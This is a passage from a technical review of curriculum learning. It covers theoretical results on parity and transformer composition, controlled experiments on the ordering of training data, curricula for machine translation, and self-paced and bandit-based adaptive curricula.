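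The ranking depends on the other settings. When the initial weights were large, anti-curriculum did best, probably because easy examples do little to remove large irrelevant weights. Initial weights also explained much of the dispute over Elman's network. Even with everything tuned, anti-curriculum beat the curriculum in one region, where the dataset was small and contained few easy examples. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (Mignacco and Mori, 2025) used control theory to compute the best schedule for the same model instead of comparing schedules chosen in advance. Under strong weight decay, the best schedule put hard examples first, but when the learning rate was optimised too, easy examples came first.

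The final benefit disappears altogether in batch learning, where the student trains on each stage's data repeatedly until it converges. The loss in this model is convex, so the last stage has a single minimum, and that minimum depends only on the last stage's data. Nothing remains of the earlier stages. Saglietti and colleagues restored the effect by adding a penalty to the second stage for moving away from the first stage's solution:

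penalty = (γ/2) × (squared distance from the first solution)

If the model has one parameter w, the first-stage solution is a, and the second-stage loss is ½(w − b)², training ends at w = (b + γa)/(1 + γ). When γ = 0, it ends at b, so the first stage has no effect on the end point. When γ = 1, it ends halfway between a and b.

With a well-chosen penalty, the curriculum usually gave the highest final accuracy, followed by anti-curriculum and then ordinary training. The gain was largest when few components were relevant and the share of easy examples was similar to the share of relevant components. When more than half the components were relevant, splitting the data into stages could hurt more than it helped.

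Saglietti and colleagues also tried the linked version on photographs. They placed two CIFAR-10 images side by side, trained a single-layer network, again with a convex loss, to classify the left one, and made examples harder by raising the contrast of the right one. The curriculum improved accuracy on hard examples, especially when a large share of the data was easy. Deep networks can carry traces of early training into the final solution without the linking penalty, but this theory doesn't show how large those traces are.

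### Parity functions

The theoretical gain is much larger for learning parities. The input is a string of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner has to find which k bits matter, and if d = 100 and k = 5, there are about 75 million possible sets. When the bits are uniformly random, the label is uncorrelated with the product of any other set, even one that contains four of the correct five bits. A learner that improves its guess gradually therefore gets no signal that it is getting closer.

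Strings with very few −1s are much more informative. If exactly one bit is −1, the label is −1 when that bit belongs to the hidden set and +1 when it doesn't. More generally, if each bit has average value μ, the covariance between the label and a bit in the hidden set is

μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1)

and for any other bit it is 0. With k = 5 and μ = 0.98 the covariance is 0.037, which is small but detectable. With uniform bits, μ = 0 and it vanishes.

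*A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) turns this into a curriculum with two steps. The network first trains on strings with few −1s, which reveal the hidden set, and then on uniform strings, which teach it to compute the parity of that set on any string. Cornacchia and Mossel proved that a two-layer network can learn this way with computation that grows roughly as d³k⁸. If gradient methods of limited precision train only on uniform strings, they need computation that grows at least about as fast as d to a power proportional to k.

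A small network trained with the curriculum learned a parity of 20 bits out of 100 in 16,000 epochs, while one trained without it was still no better than chance after 25,000. With the curriculum, the error on uniform strings stayed at 50% throughout the first stage and dropped sharply only after the switch to the second stage, so testing the network on uniform strings before the switch would have suggested that the easy examples had taught it nothing.

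Cornacchia and Mossel acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Their curriculum requires labelled strings from specially chosen distributions, so the two networks train on different data. The benefit may come from including the easy strings rather than from their order.

*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) compares learners with and without a curriculum on the same dataset. A small fraction ρ of the strings have few −1s, which makes them easy, and the rest are uniformly random. The curriculum learner finds the easy strings by counting −1s, trains on them first and then uses the whole dataset. This lets a two-layer network learn any parity of fixed size k in a number of steps roughly proportional to the string length d. If k is at least 6 and ρ is below about 1/d^(3+δ) for some positive δ, networks of similar size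 trained without the curriculum need at least about d^(1+δ) steps, because random batches contain too few easy strings for their signal to stand out from the noise of the uniform ones.

This separation holds on shared data, but it is narrower than the earlier result because it concerns only training steps. Abbe and colleagues prove no corresponding gap in the number of examples. The lower bound also assumes that noise is added to the gradient and that batches are very large, at least about 1/ρ². For d = 100 and δ = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, one string in 100 million is easy and a batch holds at least 10¹⁶ strings.

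Their experiments are closer to practice, with batches of 64 and a network with four hidden layers. When the target was the parity of 5 bits out of 100, the easy strings had one −1 on average. The curriculum reduced the number of examples needed, and the reduction was largest when 1% of the strings were easy. As the share of easy strings grew, the curriculum saved fewer training steps, and when half were easy it slowed learning. It also hardly helped when the target was the sum of a product of two bits and a product of six, perhaps because ordinary training can already learn a product of two bits.

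Cornacchia and Mossel also constructed functions on which a curriculum fails. In a "Hamming mixture", the label is the parity of one set of bits when the string has few +1s and of a different set when it has many. A curriculum that starts with few +1s teaches the network the first set, which doesn't help it learn the second. For any curriculum with a fixed number of steps, there is a mixture of this kind on which it fails. Cornacchia and Mossel conjecture that changing the distribution continuously would work.

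*Learning through Internalization* (2026) uses another curriculum for parity that keeps the inputs the same but gradually reduces the help the model gets. The model first learns to write out a chain of intermediate results. Training then removes these one at a time, with the aim of getting the model to give the final answer directly.

### Composing functions in transformers

Many reasoning problems require several steps, each using the result of the last. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a formal version of such problems for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In the paper's everyday example, a model reads that John is a quarterback and that there is a football game on Sunday, and must work out when John will play. The text gives two of the links, but the model must already know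 that a quarterback plays football.

The formal task uses N objects. The input contains k shuffles of them, and the model must learn another k hidden shuffles from data. Starting from one object, the model applies hidden and visible shuffles in turn and names the object it ends on. The task gets harder as k grows.

Wang and colleagues prove that learning takes computation or data exponential in k if all the training examples have full length k. The proof covers learners that receive only averages over the data, to limited precision, a standard stand-in for gradient descent. A curriculum that trains on chains of length 1, then 2, 4, 8 and so on avoids this exponential growth. Each new layer of the transformer learns to join two chains of the previous length. The number of examples needed at each stage grows roughly as k⁴N⁶, so doubling k multiplies it by 16.

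They then prove that a transformer also succeeds when it trains on all these lengths at once, with the same bound on the number of examples. The layers still learn in order, because until one layer has learned its chains, its output carries no signal for the next layer, whose gradient is therefore zero. The first layer learns in the first step, the second in the second step, and so on. In an experiment, a standard transformer learned chains of length 4 when trained on a mixture of lengths 1, 2 and 4, but failed when trained on length 4 alone.

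The benefit here comes from including easy examples, whether or not they come first. But in the setting of Abbe and colleagues, training in random order failed even though the data included easy examples. The amount of easy data probably explains the difference. The mixture of Wang and colleagues gives every length equal weight in the loss, while easy strings in the parity theorem are too rare to influence a random batch. Ordering by difficulty may therefore matter most when easy examples are scarce, and increasing their share might work as well.

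In the multiplication experiments of *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, mixed training progressed steadily when the problems' difficulty levels were closely spaced. When there were wide gaps between levels, performance on the harder problems stayed flat for long periods and sometimes never improved.

Other theorems compare training with and without a curriculum. In *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) model reasoning as a path through a tree. If a model picks the right branch half the time at each of 20 steps, it completes the path about once in a million attempts, so it almost never earns a reward. They prove that reinforcement learning needs exponentially many samples without a curriculum, but only polynomially many if the paths gradually get longer or the hints gradually get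 fewer.

*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) gives conditions under which an easy-to-hard curriculum has a higher guaranteed reward when a model trains repeatedly on its own answers. The conditions are harder to meet when the budget is small or the jumps in difficulty are large. Even when they are met, the curriculum can end up with a lower actual reward, because the other method may exceed its own guarantee by more.

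### Assumptions and predictions that experiments can test

| Model | Main assumption | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | hard examples differ only in having noisier labels | the advantage of easy examples shrinks as the learning rate falls |
| Covariance condition | the best model's lead is greatest on easy examples | easy-first training backfires when a shortcut fits the easy examples |
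| Teacher and student | the true rule is linear and ignores many inputs | the gain grows with the share of irrelevant inputs |
| Parity | easy examples reveal the relevant bits but are rare | the gain disappears as easy examples become common |
| Composition | training data includes labelled chains of intermediate lengths | a mixture works about as well as an ordered sequence |

The proofs also rely on convenient training procedures. Those in both parity papers assume that the network is trained one layer at a time, and Wang and colleagues fix some of the transformer's weights in advance and take a single large step for each layer. Their experiments with more ordinary networks suggest that the effects don't depend entirely on these choices, though the tasks were still artificial.

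Experiments with people give some support to the prediction about irrelevant inputs. Saglietti and colleagues point out that Pashler and Mozer found no benefit from easy-first training when every feature mattered, and a strong benefit when three-quarters of the features were irrelevant. These results cover only two proportions of irrelevant features, but researchers could easily test others by varying the number in a network's training data.

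Evidence is divided on whether a mixture is enough. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared curricula with random sampling for training language models on synthetic deduction problems and found no consistent advantage under a fixed budget. The composition theorem would predict this, because a random sample already includes easy problems. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) compared each curriculum with a fixed mixture that gave the same total exposure to each difficulty level. Moving from easy to hard gave better results on the hardest levels, while moving from hard to easy often gave worse ones. Since total exposure was equal, the difference came from timing. The same easy-to-hard path could also help or hurt depending on how quickly training moved along it.

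An experiment based on the parity results could help explain why such studies disagree. An experimenter could vary the share of easy problems from one in a thousand to one in two. At each share, they would compare an ordered run with a mixed run that has the same total exposure to each difficulty level. If the parity theorem describes real training, the ordered run's advantage should be largest when easy problems are rare.

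## Controlled experiments that change only the order of a fixed dataset

The most direct test of a curriculum is to train networks on the same labelled examples in different orders and compare how well they do on new examples. Researchers have done this many times since 2009, mostly with images. The first results favoured easy-to-hard order, but a far larger study in 2020 found no benefit under normal conditions. It did find gains when training was very short or many labels were wrong.

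### Early positive results

Bengio and colleagues ran their cleanest comparison on a perceptron, a single-layer classifier, which made one update on each of 200 artificial examples. Some of the inputs were irrelevant to the label, and an example counted as easy if most of those inputs were zero. Over 500 repetitions, easy-first order gave a significantly lower average error than random order. Each example appeared only once, so the gain couldn't have come from repeating the easy ones.

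In their better-known experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart in pictures. The easy training set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and the target set contained the full range of shapes. Each run started on the easy set, switched to the target set after 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 epochs, and lasted at most 256 epochs in total. They tested each switch point with 20 random starts. Switching after 128 epochs, half the maximum, gave the lowest test error.

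The curriculum network had seen twice as many different images as a network trained on the target set alone, so Bengio and colleagues trained a third network on both sets mixed together as a control. It did about as well as a curriculum that switched after 16 epochs, and significantly worse than the best one. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the mixed network was still training on easy shapes at the end, while the curriculum network finished on images like those in the test.

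They also trained a small language model to score the last word of five-word windows from Wikipedia. The first pass used only windows made up of the 5,000 most common words, and each later pass added another 5,000 words, up to 20,000. After about a billion updates, this model overtook one trained on the full vocabulary from the start. At the end, the average logarithm of the correct word's rank was 2.78, versus 2.83 without the curriculum. If these are natural logarithms, the correct word typically came about 16th instead of 17th. The difference was statistically significant but small, and no control run withheld windows at random.

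Hacohen and Weinshall included a random-order control. In their main experiment, a small image network learned to distinguish five kinds of small mammal from 2,500 training images. Over 50 runs, the network learned faster and reached higher final accuracy with the curriculum than with ordinary training. The random-order control did about as well as ordinary training, so the improvement came from the difficulty ranking.

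They tuned the learning rate separately for each condition. Ordinary training has no pacing settings, so they tried more learning rates for it to keep the number of combinations about the same in every condition. The pretrained network that ranked the images might have brought in outside knowledge, but a ranking from an earlier run of the same small network gave similar final accuracy. Repeating this, with each run ranking images for the next, brought no further gain and eventually did harm. An image wrongly ranked as easy gets more training, so it looks even easier in the next ranking.

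The benefit was larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has ten, and it shrank when Hacohen and Weinshall used a larger standard network. They suggest that on an easier task, a random batch already contains enough easy examples, which fits the theoretical result that order matters most when easy examples are rare. A single jump from the easiest images to the full dataset worked about as well as a gradual increase, so most of the benefit came from the start of training.

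### The order in which networks learn anyway

Wu and colleagues first tested whether networks learn images in a consistent order under ordinary training. For 142 combinations of network design and training method, they recorded the epoch after which the network always classified each CIFAR-10 image correctly. Networks of similar design learned the images in similar orders. The orders were much more similar among convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, than between convolutional and fully connected networks. Wu and colleagues call the order in which a network learns the images an implicit curriculum.

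This learning order also correlated with other difficulty scores. An image's loss after 10 epochs had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the epoch at which the same network learned the image, and 0.82 with the image's loss in a different network after 10 epochs. But the loss after 200 epochs had a correlation of at most 0.10 with any other score.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a curriculum changes what a network learns first. Their schedule started with a fifth of the images and reached the full dataset after 80% of training. Showing easy images first hardly changed the order in which the network learned the images, but showing hard images first led it to learn difficult images sooner.

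### A search over 180 pacing functions

Wu and colleagues then tested whether any curriculum could beat ordinary training. They ranked images by the c-score, which measures how reliably networks classify an image correctly after training only on other images. Memorising an image therefore can't make it rank as easier.

They combined this ranking with 180 pacing functions. The functions came in six shapes, such as a straight line or a sudden step, and each shape had two settings:

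- the starting share of the data, from 0.25% to 80%;
- the point at which the full dataset comes into use, from 1% to 160% of the way through training.

At the 160% setting, training ends before the model uses the full dataset. Wu and colleagues ran every pacing function with easy-first, hard-first and random order, using three random seeds for each, for a total of 1,620 runs for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, plus 540 runs of ordinary training. They trained more than 25,000 models across all their experiments.

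A search this large will find apparent winners by chance. If every pacing function were exactly as good as ordinary training, and the accuracy of a single run varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of 180 three-run averages would still be expected to be almost half a point above the true mean. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues divided the 540 ordinary runs into 180 groups of three and used the best group's average as their baseline, which gave ordinary training as many chances at a high score as each of the three orders.

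Many curricula beat the plain average of the ordinary runs, but none was significantly better than the corrected baseline. Order made no visible difference, and random order produced both the best average on CIFAR-10 and the best single run on CIFAR-100. The same search on FOOD101, which has 75,000 training photographs of food, also found no significant gain.

Wu and colleagues' results may differ from Hacohen and Weinshall's because Wu and colleagues trained on 45,000 images, while Hacohen and Weinshall's main experiment used 2,500. The two teams also treated the learning rate differently. Wu and colleagues used the same one throughout, although a small starting pool may need a different one. This could have hurt the easy-first runs, but it should have hurt the random-order and hard-first runs as well, and all three performed about equally.

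### Very short training

The standard CIFAR runs lasted 35,200 updates, or 100 passes over the data. Wu and colleagues repeated the search with shorter runs, in which the learning rate still fell to zero by the last update.

| Updates | Equivalent passes in ordinary training | Result on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 35,200 | 100 | no order beats the corrected baseline |
| 17,600 | 50 | curriculum no better than ordinary training |
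| 1,760 | 5 | curriculum better than ordinary training |
| 352 | 1 | larger gain from the curriculum; random order also helps |

Hard-first order did not help in the short runs. At 352 updates, even a random-order pool beat ordinary training, so some of the gain came from using fewer images more often. Many of the best schedules for runs of this length started with a small pool and kept it small for much of training. For instance, a run that used only the easiest tenth of the images would train on 4,500 images ten times each, while ordinary training would use all 45,000 once. Ranking the images by difficulty helped further, but these runs changed which images the network trained on as well as their order.

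On FOOD101, curricula also helped when training lasted only the equivalent of five passes through the data. Wu and colleagues suggest that nearly all images are still hard for a network with so little training, so training mainly on the easier ones helps.

### Wrong labels

Wu and colleagues imitated messy data by scrambling the labels of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the CIFAR-100 training images, then recomputed the c-scores. Easy-first order now beat ordinary training, random order and hard-first order by a large margin at every noise level, even in runs of the full 35,200 updates. It also did best on FOOD101N, a set of 310,000 food photographs with naturally noisy labels, though they ran each schedule there only once.

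The gain came from excluding mislabelled images. With 20% or 60% of the labels wrong, the best schedules excluded all of these images throughout training. The c-score ranks them as hard because a network trained on other images tends to predict an image's true class, which conflicts with a scrambled label. When 20% of the labels are wrong, a schedule that trains only on the easiest 80% of images therefore uses nearly all the clean ones and few mislabelled ones.

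A schedule like this is ordinary random training on a cleaned dataset. It uses the difficulty score only as a filter and does not progress from easy to hard examples. At 40% noise, the matching schedule would have started with 60% of the data, but the search did not include that setting. The curriculum still performed best there, although its best schedule either trained on some wrong labels or left out some correct ones. These experiments do not show that the mislabelled images would have become useful later in training.

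An experimenter could separate the effects of filtering and ordering by first removing the images with suspect labels, then comparing easy-first with random order on the rest. Wu and colleagues' result on the original CIFAR images, which have fairly clean labels, suggests that order would then make little difference in a long training run.

### A hundred curricula for translation

In language, researchers disagree more about what makes an example difficult. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Exploration of Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English translation models on about 150,000 sentence pairs from TED talks. They used ten difficulty scores, based on sentence length, word frequency or the confidence of a smaller translation model. They combined each score with five schedules and two learning rates, for 100 curricula in total.

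Twenty of these finished training sooner than the ordinary run with no real loss of quality. They had little else in common. This table gives the training time in thousands of batches, followed by the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one (higher is better):

| Difficulty score and order | Lower learning rate | Higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 73; 28.1 | 79; 29.95 |
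| German word frequency, easy first | 72; 28.2 | 79; 27.3 |
| German word frequency, hard first | 69; 28.5 | 51; 30.0 |
| Smaller model's confidence, easy first | 56; 27.0 | 59; 30.1 |
| Smaller model's confidence, hard first | 80; 27.9 | 69; 29.9 |
| Length of both sentences, easy first | 113; 27.0 | 155; 29.4 |
| Length of both sentences, hard first | 189; 26.3 | 148; 30.7 |

For sentences ranked by word frequency (the average rarity of their words), hard-first order was better at both learning rates. Zhang and colleagues report that this curriculum saved 19% to 30% of training time, but the figures in their results table work out to 5% and 35%. For sentences ranked by the smaller model's confidence, easy-first order saved time at both learning rates but lost about a point of BLEU at the lower one. Ordering by sentence length saved almost no time.

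Luck may account for some of the 20 successes, because Zhang and colleagues compared the 50 curricula at each learning rate with a single baseline figure. When they changed only how often one curriculum introduced harder sentences, training took between 56,000 and 108,000 batches, with no clear trend, and translation quality barely changed. The baseline took 73,000 batches, well inside that range. A correction like the one Wu and colleagues applied might have removed many of the apparent gains.

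The translation runs also show that an early comparison can overstate a curriculum's final benefit. After seven checkpoints at the lower learning rate, the ordinary model had a BLEU score of 2.84, and the model trained with the best curriculum had 14.7. By the end of training, they scored 28.1 and 28.4.

### Difficulty measured with a series of models

More recent work has looked for better difficulty scores. Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up*, define difficulty with a series of models ordered from weakest to strongest. A problem is "transitional" at a given level if every model below that level fails on it and every model at or above it succeeds. They compare this with a simplified C-score that only counts how many models in the series solve a problem. With four models, the two scores treat problems like this:

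| Problem | Weakest model | Second | Third | Strongest | Models that solve it | Transitional level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fails | solves | solves | solves | 3 | second model |
| B | fails | fails | solves | solves | 2 | third model |
| C | fails | solves | fails | solves | 2 | none |
| D | solves | solves | solves | solves | 4 | none |

By simple counting, B and C are equally hard. The stricter rule leaves out C, because the second model may have solved it by luck or a shortcut. It also leaves out problems that all or none of the models solve. The resulting curriculum goes through the levels one at a time, from easy to hard, with the same number of updates on each.

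Inamdar and colleagues tested it on school maths problems with small Qwen2.5 language models. They built their series from models of different sizes, from saved stages of one training run, or from one model given between 0 and 16 worked examples in its prompt. Easy-first training on transitional problems usually gave the highest test accuracy, ahead of ordinary sampling and of curricula based on problem length, number of reasoning steps or the C-score. The margin was smaller with the prompt-based series. In one setting, the curriculum only matched ordinary sampling. There, a model with half a billion parameters trained on problems selected using its own saved stages.

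Another test used Maia-2, a chess model that can imitate players of different strengths. Compared with ordinary sampling, easy-first order improved accuracy by 9.9% for transitional positions from real games and by 6.0% for transitional puzzles. Ordering by the number of legal moves reduced accuracy by 7.3%, and ordering by solution length or human rating made little difference. These percentages can't be used to rank the difficulty measures directly, because each curriculum had a test set chosen by its own measure. A separate experiment tested models trained on game positions on a common set of chess puzzles. The model trained with the transitional curriculum solved 35.5% of them, more than any of the alternatives.

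Choosing transitional problems helps even without an easy-to-hard order. In the main puzzle experiment, models trained on these problems in random or even hard-first order also beat models trained with ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling uses updates on problems that the model can already solve or that even the strongest model in the series cannot.

The random-order comparison doesn't fully isolate order either. In the series built from models of different sizes, the hardest level contained only 5% of the transitional problems, so it would take up about 5% of training under random sampling, compared with 25% under the curriculum. Comparing easy-first with hard-first order isolates order better, because both give every level equal time. Easy-first order consistently did better than hard-first, so order did matter in these experiments.

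However, the runs were very short. The maths models were updated at most 15 times, on 32 or 64 problems each time, so they saw fewer than 1,000 of the 6,500 available problems. The curriculum's advantage in such short runs fits Wu and colleagues' finding that curricula help when training time is limited. In the series comparing models of different sizes, Inamdar and colleagues gave a larger model a few more updates, and the curriculum's advantage shrank.

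It remains unclear whether one difficulty score is best across tasks. Rampp, Milling and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Definition of Difficulty Matter?*, compared common scores on CIFAR-10 and on recordings of everyday sound scenes. Curricula tended to work better when their scores were stable across random seeds. Jia and colleagues compared maths curricula on three language models with four to eight billion parameters, holding the data and training budget constant. Data order affected the results, but no curriculum was best throughout. *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* sorts difficulty scores by whether they need information about the target task and whether they need results from a model. It warns that scores from different groups may not measure the same thing, so a failure of sentence length, for example, is little evidence that model-based scores would also fail.

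### Single passes and rare rewards

Experiments on small labelled datasets need little compute, so researchers can run each condition many times and add the right controls. They can then detect modest effects and identify gains that come from luck or filtering. But these runs make many passes over the data, so the effect of the early order can fade. Even if a curriculum introduces the full dataset only after 80% of a 100-pass run, the model still trains on all of it for about 20 passes. In contrast, a language model trained once on each document, with all the easy text first, never revisits that text and may forget some of it before training ends.

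Wu and colleagues intended their 352-update runs to imitate training on very large datasets, where repeated passes are impractical. But a curriculum in those runs could repeat a small set of easy images, and that may be why it helped. A model with an almost unlimited supply of text can train on new easy examples instead, so evidence on single-pass training has to come from pretraining experiments.

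The results carry over even less well to reinforcement learning with rare rewards, because a model can learn from a labelled example even when its answer is wrong. If an image classifier gives the correct class a probability of 1%, the standard loss pushes it strongly towards that class. A reinforcement learning model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts usually gets no signal from it under GRPO, because every attempt in the group tends to fail. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the network could learn from hard images from the first update, so a curriculum never had to make them learnable.

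## Experiments in which the learner's progress sets the pace

In those experiments the schedule was fixed before training began. An adaptive curriculum instead uses measurements of the model during training to decide what it trains on next. This might match the data better to what the model can currently learn. It also makes results harder to interpret, because the examples chosen and their order both depend on the model.

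### Self-paced learning

*Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models* (Kumar, Packer and Koller, 2010) presents self-paced learning, a method for training models that must infer information missing from the labels. For example, the label "car" may not include the car's position in the image, so the model has to infer the position while it learns what cars look like. Bad early estimates can trap training in a poor local minimum. Self-paced learning reduces this risk by starting with examples that the current model already fits well.

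Each example i gets a weight vᵢ of 0 or 1. The method then minimises

r(w) + Σ vᵢℓᵢ(w) − λ Σ vᵢ

over both the model's parameters w and the weights v. Here ℓᵢ is the example's loss, and r is the usual penalty on large parameters. Including an example changes the total by ℓᵢ − λ, so it pays to include it exactly when its loss is below the threshold λ. Training alternates between choosing the weights for the current model and refitting the model to the chosen examples. The threshold rises each round (by 30% in these experiments) until every example is in use.

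In a simple example, the model is a single number w, which should match the five labels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14. The loss is the squared error, with no penalty r. Ordinary training would settle on the mean, w = 4. Self-paced learning starts at this value with a threshold of 10.

| Label | Loss at w = 4 | Below 10? | Loss at w = 2 | Below 13? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | no | 4 | yes |
| 1 | 9 | yes | 1 | yes |
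| 2 | 4 | yes | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | yes | 1 | yes |
| 14 | 100 | no | 144 | no |

The first round includes only the labels 1, 2 and 3, and refitting moves w to 2. The threshold then rises to 13, which adds the label 0, and refitting moves w to 1.5. The label 14 now has a loss of 156, so it is included only after the threshold has risen eleven times in all. Refitting then returns w to 4.

Kumar and colleagues found that the benefit of self-paced learning varied a lot. In 40 paired runs on grouping noun phrases that refer to the same thing, it reached a significantly better value of the training objective than ordinary training in 11 runs and a worse value in one. They also trained classifiers to recognise which DNA sequences bind to each of five proteins. For three proteins, the test error changed by less than 0.1 points. For another it fell by 0.6 points, and for the last it fell by 4.6 points,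 from 35.4% to 30.8%, because ordinary training had got stuck in a bad local minimum. Self-paced learning on the DNA task took 56% longer on average than ordinary training.

### Why the threshold protects against bad labels

Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015), in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, worked out what the alternating procedure minimises at a fixed threshold. Once the weights take their best values, the objective is, apart from a constant and the penalty r,

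Σ min(ℓᵢ, λ)

This is the ordinary loss with a cap on each example. Above the cap, an example's gradient is zero, so it has no influence on the model. With λ = 13, the label 14 adds 13 to the total whether w is 1.5 or 2, so it can't pull w upwards. Mislabelled examples and outliers usually have large losses, so the cap limits the damage they can do. Meng and colleagues also showed that the capped total never increases from one round to the next while the threshold is fixed. *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective* (2017) later proved that the procedure converges to critical points of the capped objective, where the slope is zero.

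Self-paced learning protects against bad labels only while the threshold is low. The full schedule ends with ordinary training on all the examples, and in a convex problem like the five-label example, the earlier stages have no effect on the final result. To keep the benefit, an experimenter has to stop before the bad labels enter. Self-paced learning then works as a filter, like the schedules that did best on Wu and colleagues' scrambled labels.

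The cap also creates new local minima, so the starting point matters. If the five-label example starts at w = 14 with a threshold of 10, only the label 14 has a loss below the threshold, so w stays at 14 and the model treats the other four labels as outliers. Kumar and colleagues began with two rounds of ordinary training, which makes such a start less likely.

### Hard examples that never enter

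A high loss can mean that a label is wrong, or that it is correct but rare. If 14 were the only example of an unusual case, the threshold would remove the example the model could learn most from. Exclusion also reinforces itself, because an excluded example's loss can rise as the model fits the others, as the loss of the label 14 did in the table. *RAISE* (2025), which proposes a method for selecting data for instruction tuning (training a language model to follow instructions), lists discarding valuable hard examples as a limitation of self-paced learning. It adds that loss is often a poor guide to the measure people care about, such as accuracy.

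One remedy is to reward variety. Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Paced Learning with Diversity*, divide the examples into groups, by clustering if necessary, and rank each group by loss. The example with rank i in its group enters if its loss is below

λ + γ / (√i + √(i − 1))

The second term is γ for the easiest example in a group, 0.41γ for the next and 0.32γ for the third. The paper illustrates the problem with videos of rock climbing. Four clips of outdoor bouldering had losses of 0.05, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.13, and the easiest clips in two other groups had losses of 0.15 and 0.17. A plain threshold of 0.125 would admit three bouldering clips and none from the other groups. With λ = 0.03 and γ = 0.15, the threshold is 0.18 for the easiest clip in each group and 0.09 for the second, which admits one clip from each group.

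Jiang and colleagues trained detectors for 20 kinds of event in a collection of about 32,000 videos, with ten positive examples per event. Mean average precision (out of 100) was 8.3 with ordinary training. Over ten random starts, it averaged 8.6 with plain self-paced learning and 9.8 with the diversity term. Jiang and colleagues emphasise the best of the ten starts, 9.6 and 12.1, which makes both methods look better than they were on average. The average gain from plain self-paced learning was smaller than its margin of error (±0.42). Putting too much weight on variety lets outliers back in. With λ = 0, for example, the method picked a video of a bear climbing a rock.

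Another remedy is to add outside knowledge about which examples should come early. In *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2015), a person supplies a ranking and the model chooses its weights within a limit such as

Σ aᵢvᵢ ≤ c

where examples that should come early have a smaller cost aᵢ. The ranking is only a suggestion, and the current losses can override it. But if all the costs are positive, this limit can't bring in an example whose loss is above the threshold, since leaving it out lowers the objective and uses up none of the limit. Someone who knows that particular hard examples matter would need a rule that guarantees them a place.

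### Competence that follows a clock

Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues (2019), in *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, define a model's competence c(t) as the share of the ranked training data it may use at step t, which makes it a pacing function. They rank sentences by length or by the rarity of their words. Their best formula is

c(t) = min(1, √(t(1 − c₀²)/T + c₀²))

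where c₀ = 0.01 is the starting share and T is the step at which all the data comes into use. The square root comes from adding sentences at a rate proportional to 1/c, because a new sentence gets drawn less often from a larger pool. If T is 20,000, the model uses the easiest 1% of sentences at the start, 10% at step 200, half at step 5,000 and 71% at step 10,000.

This table gives the BLEU scores of transformers trained with the square-root formula and word rarity. The last column shows the time the curriculum needed to match the best ordinary run, as a share of that run's time.

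| Translation | Ordinary training | Ordinary, with learning rate schedule | Curriculum | Time to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Vietnamese | 28.06 | 29.77 | 29.81 | 31% |
| French to English | 34.05 | 34.88 | 35.83 | 39% |
| English to German | below 2 | 27.95 | 30.16 | 55% |

The learning rate schedule accounts for nearly all of the final gain on Vietnamese, but not on the other two pairs. In recurrent networks, an older design that is easier to train, the curriculum added less than one point. Platanios and colleagues chose T by training a model without a curriculum and noting when it reached about 90% of its final score. The time savings don't include that run. They also had no random-order control, so some of the gain could come from starting with a small pool of sentences, regardless of their difficulty.

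Competence in this formula depends only on the step count, not on any measure of what the model has learned. A model that had learned nothing by step 5,000 would have the same competence as one that was nearly finished. *Dynamic Curriculum Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2020) points out that translation models trained on little data improve slowly at first, which is when the square-root formula adds sentences fastest. The paper replaces the step count with the model's performance on a separate development set.

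*Norm-Based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) estimates competence from the length of the model's word vectors, which grows during training. On a large Chinese-to-English dataset, the method scored 25.25 BLEU, compared with 24.30 for a curriculum paced by a fixed schedule. It matched the model trained without a curriculum in 45,000 updates instead of 60,000. But the method also changed the difficulty score and gave sentences different weights, so measuring competence may explain only part of the gain.

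### Teachers rewarded for learning progress

A different approach divides the data into tasks and lets a second algorithm, the teacher, choose the next one. This problem resembles a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown payouts, so algorithms for it are known as bandits. A bandit mostly picks the options that have given high rewards but keeps trying the others in case their rewards have changed. For a teacher, the options are tasks and the reward is learning progress.

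Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, tested several measures of progress. The simplest, prediction gain, is the fall in loss on a batch after one update on that same batch:

gain = L(x, θ) − L(x, θ′)

where θ and θ′ are the parameters before and after the update. The teacher divides this by the batch's processing time, and makes 5% of its choices uniformly at random. Prediction gain has a known bias. An update usually lowers the loss on its own batch even if the batch is pure noise, so the measure favours tasks with noisy gradients. Testing on a fresh batch from the same task removes the bias but makes each measurement less precise.

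In one experiment, a network had to read a sequence and write it out several times. The sequence length and the number of repeats each ranged from 1 to 13, giving 169 tasks, and the goal was to learn the hardest one. Training on that task alone failed completely. The best method for choosing tasks rewarded growth in the amount of information stored in the network's weights. With this method, the network learned the hardest task about twice as fast as with uniform sampling. The method chose short sequences with many repeats first, then long sequences with few.

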